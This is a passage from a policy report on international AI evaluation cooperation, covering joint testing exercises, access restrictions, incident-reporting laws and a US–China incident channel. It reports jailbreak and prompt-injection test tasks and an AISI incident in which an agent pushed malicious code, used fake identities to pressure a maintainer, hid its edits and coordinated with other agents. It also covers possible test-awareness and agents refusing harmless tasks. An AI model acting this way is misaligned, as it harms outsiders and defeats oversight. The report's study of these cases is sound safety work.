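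Migration can change how many papers count as international without changing how much researchers collaborate. If a Chinese and an American researcher work in the same Californian laboratory, their joint papers don't count as international until the Chinese researcher moves to Beijing. Return migration could therefore increase the number of US–China papers. However, US–China collaboration on AI seems to have peaked in 2019, just before the share of researchers staying in China rose sharply. Returnees' old contacts evidently didn't keep joint work growing, though political tension may have reduced both migration and collaboration.

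A researcher who returns home after years abroad may have contacts there that someone who never left would lack. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he wrote papers with some of the best-known researchers in the field. He returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023, and American startups now build products on its Kimi models. An American who found a dangerous flaw in Kimi might well know a former colleague of Yang's who could pass on a warning. DeepSeek has similar connections, since 80 of the 356 authors in the Hoover Institution study have had an American affiliation.

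These connections will become rarer if fewer students leave China. The decline would be slow, because people who studied abroad in the 2010s will be running laboratories and companies for decades. A government that judged its rules by this year's collaborations would therefore miss most of the harm.

Less migration should do the least harm to the science of evaluation, which relies mostly on published methods. It should do more harm to red-teaming, which relies on skills that people learn by working together. A company is also more likely to act quickly on an incident report from abroad if one of its employees knows and trusts the sender.

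Some researchers who avoid the United States may go to allied countries instead. MacroPolo found that Britain, South Korea and continental Europe had become slightly more popular destinations by 2022. If an Indian safety researcher chose London over Berkeley, AISI or a British university would gain the skills that an American laboratory lost, and could still work closely with American colleagues. Chinese researchers are less likely to make this kind of move. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that China is increasingly training and keeping researchers who might once have moved to Britain or Europe, so their usual alternative to an American laboratory is now a Chinese one.

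## Joint testing and red-teaming between governments

Conditions on research grants have done little to stop governments from testing AI models together, because government AI institutes pay their own staff. Joint testing has depended more on which governments wanted to take part, what companies agreed to share and what security officials allowed. The closest thing to a localization rule so far is a White House request that kept new American models from British testers for a few weeks in autumn 2026.

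### The Network

The US government launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET*, they agreed on four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting results, and global inclusion and information sharing. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was the first chair.

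China was not a founding member of the Network and had not joined by July 2026. No American research rule barred it from joining. The Wolf Amendment covers neither NIST nor multilateral projects, and the NSF announced its ban on listed partners almost two years after the Network's launch. Scientists from governments outside the Network attended its first meeting, so non-members can also take part in its discussions.

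In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and Britain took over as coordinator, according to DSIT, the British science ministry. American aims also changed. The 2024 mission statement referred to sharing the benefits of AI among countries at all stages of development. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described CAISI's aim in the Network as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI also promised to keep advocating for US interests in the Network.

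Those aims make Chinese membership very unlikely for now. They could also make the Network's methods harder to spread, since Chinese officials could reasonably see its testing standards as an American project, even if the standards contained only sound statistics.

### What the members have agreed

The members first published broad principles, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Under these principles, evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. The members could not agree on how flexible a standard report form should be. They also left open what evaluators should share and what they should keep secret.

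In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed more detailed guidance, *Best Practice*. It is for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor its customer, and covers only existing tests that software can grade automatically.

Testers often reword their instructions to a model until it performs well. If they then report its score on the same questions, a common mistake, they exaggerate its ability. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for experimenting, about 70–80% for refining the instructions, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

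The guidance also recommends that testers always grade different models by the same criteria. They may give each model different instructions if they want to find out the most it can do, because wording that works for one model may not work for another. They should keep complete records of each test and check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement.

The guidance does not cover red-teaming, tests of AI agents, measures of how a model tends to behave, or studies of whether AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. These categories include many of the tests that matter most for serious harm. The guidance also gives no advice on writing new tests or interpreting results. The Network says it chose this scope because new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. Secrecy may also have played a part, since ten governments can publish guidance on public tests much more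 easily than guidance on breaking safeguards.

For automated tests, the members have also not settled which checks a tester with little money should prioritise, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Nobody can reliably tell whether a model has recognised a test when its answers don't mention it. AISI says the next round of guidance will focus particularly on agents.

### How a joint test works

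The members have also run three joint tests. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the second one in detail. It had six steps:

1. Choose the models. The institutes tested Mistral Large, from a French company, and Google's Gemma 2. Anyone can download both, so neither company had to grant special access.
2. Assemble the tasks. The institutes took about 700 prompts from three public datasets. Some asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others tried to talk the model out of its safety rules.
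3. Translate them. The institutes translated the prompts into nine other languages, using both people and machines, and native speakers checked the results.
4. Run the test. Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models using its own software, Moonshot. Australia repeated the test in Mandarin and Japan repeated it in Japanese, in slightly different computing environments.
5. Grade the answers. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People at the institutes then judged the answers in their own languages, and their verdict counted if the two disagreed.
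6. Compare the results. Singapore looked for differences between languages and types of harm, and for patterns in the AI grader's mistakes.

Translation caused more trouble than one might expect. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that some prompts made no sense under Canadian law. One concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping someone copy the poem there would not have been infringement.

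This example also suggests how well the Network can manage without China. It tested models in both Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute. But the Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Allies can supply speakers of Chinese languages, but they may not judge an answer as someone in Hong Kong or Guangzhou would.

### The three exercises

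| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two in each of two strands, unnamed |
| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 in the fraud and data leakage strand |
| Tasks | Three public test sets | Over 6,000 translated prompts | 156 per language, plus two public cybersecurity test sets |
| Who ran the main tests | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore; Britain, Australia and the EU for cybersecurity |

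#### November 2024

The first exercise provides the best evidence that institutes benefit from working together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta. The American institute recorded a score of 96.4% and the Singaporean institute 89.9%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

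The teams shared their code and records and found the cause together. Their software read the model's answers differently, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If each institute had published only its own result, readers might have concluded that the test was unreliable, and nobody would have known why the results differed.

In a reading test, the three teams deliberately used different instructions. The model's scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, and the highest came from the American team, which had put the most work into its instructions. The United States also tested the model in 14 languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

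The exercise took place in October and November, and the experts met every week. They used only a public model and public questions, so export law posed little difficulty. If a rule had made them wait two months for permission to exchange code, the wait would have lasted longer than the exercise.

#### February 2025

In the second exercise, people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models were usually slightly safer in English, with results in the other languages within about 10–15% of the English results. Surprisingly, though, they did worse on privacy in English than in the other languages. The safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to get around them.

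The AI grader often missed cases where a model warned that a request was harmful and then answered it anyway. Its ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. An institute without Japanese speakers would have had no easy way to notice the discrepancy in Japanese.

#### July 2025

The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests that either led the agent to a file or web page containing hostile instructions or were vague enough that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person.

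One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These rates reflect more than dangerous behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use its tools properly. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks for these reasons. The institutes ran each test only once, so a difference of two percentage points between languages is about three tasks.

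The two AI graders disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran these tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the records. Agents solved almost no extra tasks when they could process and produce 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 2.5 million. Faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have understated their ability.

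AI has advanced so much since then that the scores are of little use for judging today's agents. The lessons about method remain more relevant. AISI called this the largest exercise the members had run, and its account of the July 2026 meeting doesn't mention a later exercise. The Network seems to have moved from running tests to writing guidance.

#### Unequal partners

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 paper, criticises how the members divided the work and calls Kenya's part in the second exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. It worked from results produced on Singapore's platform and had no recorded access to the models.

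Kenya did more in the third exercise, when it wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. France and South Korea ran their own variations on other models. The criticism still matters because a country can take part in an international test without being able to check the results. No nationality rule caused this problem, and the usual remedy would be money, computers and trained staff.

### The missing American institute

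The United States helped to lead the first exercise but is not listed among the participants in the second or third. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the same participants for the second exercise as Vij and colleagues, and neither list includes the United States. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries, but the reports name only nine participants. Japan's institute may have counted the Network's members instead.

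The United States remained in the Network. It sent a representative to the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver where the members published the third exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. CAISI hosted the next meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

None of the participants' accounts gives a reason for the American absence, but the timing suggests some possibilities. President Trump took office three weeks before the second exercise appeared, and a new administration often pauses its predecessor's projects. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, instructed CAISI to emphasise security and voluntary standards for industry. The centre is also small and may have had other work to do.

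A localization rule is an unlikely explanation. The second exercise used public models and mostly public questions, and the partners were friendly governments. Only two months earlier, the American institute had done far more sensitive work when it tested an unreleased model alongside the British institute. Reports of limits on non-citizen researchers at NIST came a year later. Officials could still have told the institute privately to stay out, but no published evidence suggests this.

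### Joint tests of company models

The Network's exercises relied mainly on open models. Testing a company's unreleased model requires the company's help, and only the British and American institutes have jointly tested such models on a significant scale.

In December 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and gave the company their findings before the model's public release. NIST describes "separate but complementary tests" by the two institutes during a limited period of access, so even this joint test consisted largely of two teams running their own tests.

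The following year, each institute focused on different weaknesses in OpenAI's products. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in an agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. AISI repeatedly tested the safeguards against biological misuse and found more than a dozen weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters.

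AISI needed more than an ordinary account to do this. OpenAI gave it versions of the models without the usual refusals, and let it see the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. An outsider sees only a refusal, but a tester with this access can see why an attack failed and adjust the next one.

By 2026 the two institutes had similar agreements with several companies. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that the companies also agreed to pre-release testing by AISI.

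The institutes also work together on methods. They have published a joint paper on how to analyse test records, which the Network's guidance recommends. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) lists the American centre, under its new title, as a technical partner. The institutes therefore seem to have parallel access to the same companies and to exchange methods, without a standing joint team.

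### The White House request

That arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

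A senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that it also wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The first reason has some merit. If a new model can find serious flaws in software, the government has good reason to repair its own computers before more people gain access. But AISI is a close ally's testing body, and it might find a dangerous flaw in the model that American testers had missed.

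Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and said only certain American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. AISI could presumably test the released versions like any customer, but it would have lost the chance to get flaws fixed before the launch, and perhaps access to versions with weaker safeguards.

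The request lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

AISI had separately paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people, and it resumed most testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For most of September, it could not have run those tests even on a model it had access to. The request would have hindered its testing more in other areas, such as biological misuse.

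The White House needed only a request, not a statute or a grant condition, because the companies appear to have signed no binding promise to give AISI their models. The request had the effect of a localization rule, since it reserved the first tests for American institutions and kept a named foreign partner waiting. A similar restriction earlier in the year was harsher. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A rule worded like that would exclude a British evaluator because of citizenship, however much the American and British institutes trusted each other.

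### What decides who gets access

Joint testing first requires the company's consent, because AISI's access to models before release has always been voluntary. OpenAI explains its agreements by the need for close collaboration with "allied governments", which suggests that a Chinese government laboratory would not get the same access even if American law allowed it.

In 2026, however, companies have had less freedom to decide who gets access to their models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A foreign institute may now have to persuade both a company and the American government.

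Contracts then determine how useful the access is, because they set how long testers have, whether they get a model without its usual safeguards, and what they may tell other governments. Companies can differ a great deal on these terms. The cybersecurity news site teiss reports that Anthropic gave CAISI unreleased models and detailed documentation, while Microsoft offered to build shared datasets and testing procedures. If a contract let only CAISI see a result, the American institute could not share it with Canada, even if no law forbade sharing.

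Even after an institute gains access, vetting can exclude some of its staff. Britain's AISI can hire foreign nationals, but some of its work requires a security check that recent arrivals in the country may struggle to pass. Exchanging staff would therefore be slower than exchanging documents.

Classification imposes the strictest limits on joint testing. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the US government can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the government created on the day it launched the Network. The taskforce draws its members from bodies such as the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Security Agency, and it tests for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers. The United States therefore shares methods for ordinary tests with nine partners but leaves the most sensitive tests to a US-only group.

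Classification differs from a localization rule because it excludes most Americans too. An American professor without a clearance can't see classified results, while a cleared British official sometimes can if the two governments have agreed to share them. But clearances normally depend on citizenship, so classification often excludes foreign researchers just as a localization rule would.

### Public contests

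Public red-teaming contests require much less trust, so they can admit more nationalities. In late 2024 Singapore held one for participants from nine Asian countries, including China, to look for cultural bias in chatbots. People who had grown up with a stereotype were good at noticing when a model repeated it in their own language.

In 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger online contest with support from AISI. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. No institute could have employed enough people to try so many approaches.

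Contests suit the search for types of attack that work on many models, because the organisers can publish the general findings and pass the details to the developers. They would be unwise to ask thousands of strangers to find ways to make a model explain how to build a biological weapon. Contestants also normally have only an ordinary user's access, so contests can't replace testing with the kind of access that OpenAI gave AISI.

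### Testing without a partner

A government can test another country's AI models without arranging access if the developers release the weights. CAISI, for example, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing permission from the company or the Chinese government. Its results, published in September 2025, compared the models with American ones on ability, cost, security and censorship. Agents built on the most secure of the three DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

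Britain does the same. AISI compared the hacking abilities of two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of leading closed models. The Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Such comparisons are very useful to a government that wants to know how soon dangerous abilities will be freely available.

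Downloading a model also helps with sensitive work, because testers can run it on their own computers and the developer never sees their questions. A joint test with DeepSeek would require much more caution about questions on pathogens.

#### What it cannot reveal

Testers who download a model learn little about the version that most people use. A company may put filters around its own chatbot or monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour, but the downloaded weights include neither safeguard. A model that looks unsafe in CAISI's laboratory might therefore be safer on the company's website, though criminals could still download the unprotected version.

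Outsiders who rely on published weights can't test a model before its release. If AISI finds a serious flaw in OpenAI's next model, OpenAI can fix it before anyone else finds it. Once a developer has published weights, nobody can recall the copies people have made. Outsiders also can't examine the developer's more advanced internal models.

Testing mistakes are also harder to catch. The Network warns that a model can perform badly because testers have compressed it or set it up incorrectly, and advises them to check their results against the developer's scores. If the scores differ, a partner could compare records with the developer, as the three institutes did in 2024. CAISI has no such arrangement with Chinese companies, so a low score might reflect either a weak model or a faulty test.

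Finally, the developer may not believe the results. When CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek, Lutnick used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Whether or not he was right, a Chinese engineer could easily dismiss the tests as trade policy. DeepSeek would have found the results harder to ignore if Chinese testers had helped design the tests.

### Which obstacles come from localization rules

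| Obstacle | Localization rule? |
|---|---|
| White House request about AISI | Yes in effect, though informal and brief |
| Block on releasing Anthropic's models to foreign nationals | Yes |
| Security checks and classified testing | Partly, since clearance often depends on citizenship |
| China's absence from the Network | No, a decision about membership |
| American absence from two exercises | Reason unpublished; probably not |
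| Companies' control of unreleased models | No, although the government can influence it |
| End of CAISI's public reports | No, it affects Americans too |
| AISI's pause in its riskiest cyber tests | No |
| Differences in method and translation | No |

All the clear cases concern access to American models, regardless of who funds the research. Exempting AI safety from the NSF's ban would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Britain needed a promise of access that a White House official could not suspend with a request, and it would probably have to negotiate that with both the US government and the companies.

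Grant rules could matter more to joint testing if the institutes relied heavily on universities. Australia already works this way. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) credits researchers from its national science agency, a university and three other outside organisations with helping on the third exercise. If CAISI asked an American university to help in the same way, and the university used a federal grant, the proposed grant rule's domestic-first test might apply even though every partner was an ally.

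The grant rules would be a much greater obstacle if the Network invited China, because the NSF's ban would keep grant-funded American teams from working with listed Chinese universities. The ban does not affect the Network's tests now because no Chinese institution takes part in them.

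## Exchange of AI incident reports across borders

Localization rules have blocked very little exchange of AI incident reports so far. Reporting laws are a bigger obstacle, because they direct reports to domestic authorities and often provide no way to share them with foreign ones. These laws also cover only severe incidents. In July 2026, an American model attacked a real software project during a British government test, and its developer probably had no legal duty to report this to anyone.

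### Warnings, confidential reports and public databases

An urgent warning about a current danger has to reach the other government within hours, but it can be short, since the receiver mainly needs to know which systems are at risk and how to protect them. The two governments don't have to trust each other with secrets, but the receiver has to believe the warning is genuine.

A confidential report helps others avoid the same mistake. It can arrive weeks later but needs far more detail, including the record of what the model did, its instructions and the safeguards that were switched off. The sender has to trust the receiver with trade secrets, personal data and perhaps a working attack.

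Public databases require the least trust and contain the least detail. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers the British test using four published reports, and dates the test's start a day later than the testers do. Its editors link the case to a similar one in August involving a Meta model, so a researcher in any country can see the pattern without asking permission. The OECD also runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries, such as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but neither database can replace the original records.

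### Where the laws send reports

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Route to foreign authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None named |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None named |
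| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |

Under SB 53, reports due within 24 hours go to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, adds deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. The AI Act separately requires incident reports on high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices, to go to national authorities.

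SB 53 lets California officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The act doesn't mention foreign authorities, so a California official who wanted to alert AISI would probably go through the federal government. Foreign researchers will also learn little from the state's publications, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the annual summary will be anonymized. New York's act follows California's closely, and New York officials would probably have to go through the federal government too.

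The EU's law is more open. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators when necessary, if an arrangement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article doesn't exclude rivals, but the EU would find it much easier to reach such an arrangement with Canada than with China.

None of these laws stops a company from sending its own report abroad. An American developer could report the same incident to officials in California, Brussels and London on the same day, as long as it left out anything that export controls or its contracts cover.

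High thresholds are probably a bigger problem than the lack of a foreign route. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as AI-assisted mass killing;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

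In the July test, the model deceived a volunteer programmer, not its developer, and injured nobody. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on actual harm. So the laws don't cover many near misses, even though researchers can learn as much from them as from disasters, and near misses are easier to discuss openly.

### Sharing among companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American. The agreement left out Chinese developers, France's Mistral, government institutes, universities and most of the companies that a misbehaving model might attack.

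No localization rule required the forum to be small. Companies may prefer a small group because each member has secrets to lose, but a small group can leave out the people who most need a warning. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face was outside the forum. According to Fortune (2026), it first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safety guardrails blocked much of the work. It then switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, which worked. A rule barring Chinese AI from American incident response would have prevented Hugging Face from using that model.

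OpenAI's public disclosure of its failure seems to have prompted Anthropic to check its own test records. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. OpenAI might also have warned Anthropic privately. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems, the earliest from April. It told its evaluation partner and tried to reach the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

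Anthropic had agreed to an investigation by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. While preparing records for METR in August, its staff found transcripts they had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). According to Anthropic, METR's initial agreement ran for eight weeks and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. Members of Congress, by contrast, complained in their letter that the company withheld information they had requested, so being in the same country as a developer doesn't guarantee access either.

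### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for the channel before President Trump and President Xi met in Washington, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both governments issued statements on 26 September. China's was one page long and light on details, according to *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

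China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry describes two separate arrangements, a China–US AI Dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the Dialogue is due in November. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, including incidents that are already public. This would give officials some practice in talking to each other, but reports of already public incidents would come too late to serve as warnings.

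Chan hoped the November talks would make the dialogue regular and produce some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders, and he thought both were feasible. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was more cautious. He said arms control was the wrong model for now, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

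Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay under human control. Later that month Brookings held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the governments were moving forward with both arrangements.

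Neither government has published the channel's triggers, staffing or response times. All three would affect whether it works:

- **Triggers.** An AI attack on a power grid would surely count. An agent that uses fake accounts to fool one programmer in Shanghai might not, even if it was the first sign of a wider problem.
- **Staffing.** A diplomat may not understand a technical warning, while an engineer may not have the authority to act on it. The channel probably needs both, at any hour.
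- **Response times.** An agent can do a great deal in one night. If the receiving side takes two days to find the right official, the message is no longer a warning.

Grant rules don't stop officials from using such a channel, but it could still fail for political reasons, as military hotlines between the two countries have.

### The July 2026 test in Britain

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well seven models could hack into a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately left internet access on, both common practice in such tests. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

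The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. Mythos 5 submitted the code to a public project on GitHub, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same task, and those agents found the messages and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

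| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 25–28 July | The agents acted against outsiders | The maintainer saw the bad code, but not who was behind it |
| 28 July | AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network; AISI stopped every run within an hour | AISI |
| By 4 August | AISI told GitHub, which helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify users | GitHub and affected users |
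| 4 August | AISI published its first report | The public |
| 28 September | AISI published a simulated test of the same behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | The public |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations | The public |

The August post doesn't give the date when AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic knew by 4 August, when it said it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). The date AISI told the companies would be worth publishing because both had other customers using related models, though normally with the filters on.

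#### What the October reports added

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's investigators tested whether Mythos 5 had really believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise, as it often claimed in its reasoning. They replayed the attack in a simulation, where they gave the model its summary of its work so far, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and let it continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would do harm.

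Once the investigators had added about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the task. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Its excuses were often poor. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use them.

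Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked despite generating statements that doing so would cause harm. Neither company could easily have learned this alone, because the comparison required models from both, with filters off and full reasoning visible. A government institute that works with several developers can use one company's incident to warn the others.

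Anthropic's own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), found that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the task's limits in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the company called the model's fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One possible reason is improved training. Another is greater awareness of being tested, which AISI thinks may partly explain the good record of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The disagreement matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave badly elsewhere. An investigation by the developer alone might have given this question less attention.

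The two organisations agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for independent review. The organisations worked together across the Atlantic without any treaty on incident reports because they already had a working relationship and both wanted answers.

### Which steps a localization rule would have blocked

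The test was the easiest step to block. If the US government's block on releasing Anthropic's models to foreign nationals had covered Mythos 5 in July, AISI could not have run the model, and this incident would not have happened. But AISI would not have discovered the behaviour either, and the developers might have first seen it in a less closely watched setting.

Restrictions on access could also have undermined the follow-up. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1. The White House request in September affected Opus 5.5. AISI had nevertheless included both models in its investigation by late October. If the restrictions had lasted, AISI would have been studying an old model's mistakes without being able to check whether the new models repeated them.

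A rule limiting the investigation to British citizens could also have harmed it, because one of the six investigators was Xander Davies, the red team's American leader. A ban on sending the records to foreign institutions would have kept them from Anthropic and METR.

The NSF's ban and the proposed grant rule would have changed nothing, because AISI and Anthropic pay their own staff. An American company also wouldn't have needed a licence under American export controls on hacking technology to send AISI a technical warning, because those controls exempt information exchanged to repair a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.

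#### If the partner were a rival

Suppose a Chinese institute downloaded an open American model for a hacking test, and the model attacked a software project in Ohio. The institute could stop the test and send GitHub a short warning without much legal difficulty, but sharing the full records would be much harder.

| Step | Britain and the United States | China and the United States |
|---|---|---|
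| Getting an unreleased model without its filters | Possible with the company's consent, unless Washington objects | Almost certainly impossible |
| Warning the victims | Allowed | Probably allowed if brief |
| Sharing full transcripts | Agreed access, with some redaction | Data and export rules could delay or forbid it |
| A review by a foreign nonprofit | Agreed with METR | Legally difficult and politically unlikely |
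| Publishing the main findings | Allowed | Probably allowed, after official review |

The transcripts would contain personal information about the American maintainer and might reveal a serious weakness in important software, so China's data rules could delay their transfer for weeks. If the FBI asked for them, the institute would also need official approval to hand them over.

Sending information to China could also be difficult. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025. An American company should be able to give Z.ai a general warning that one of its models is misbehaving, but it might need a licence to send unpublished technical details, even those it could freely give to most other foreign companies. Deciding whether a licence is required could easily take longer than fixing the flaw.

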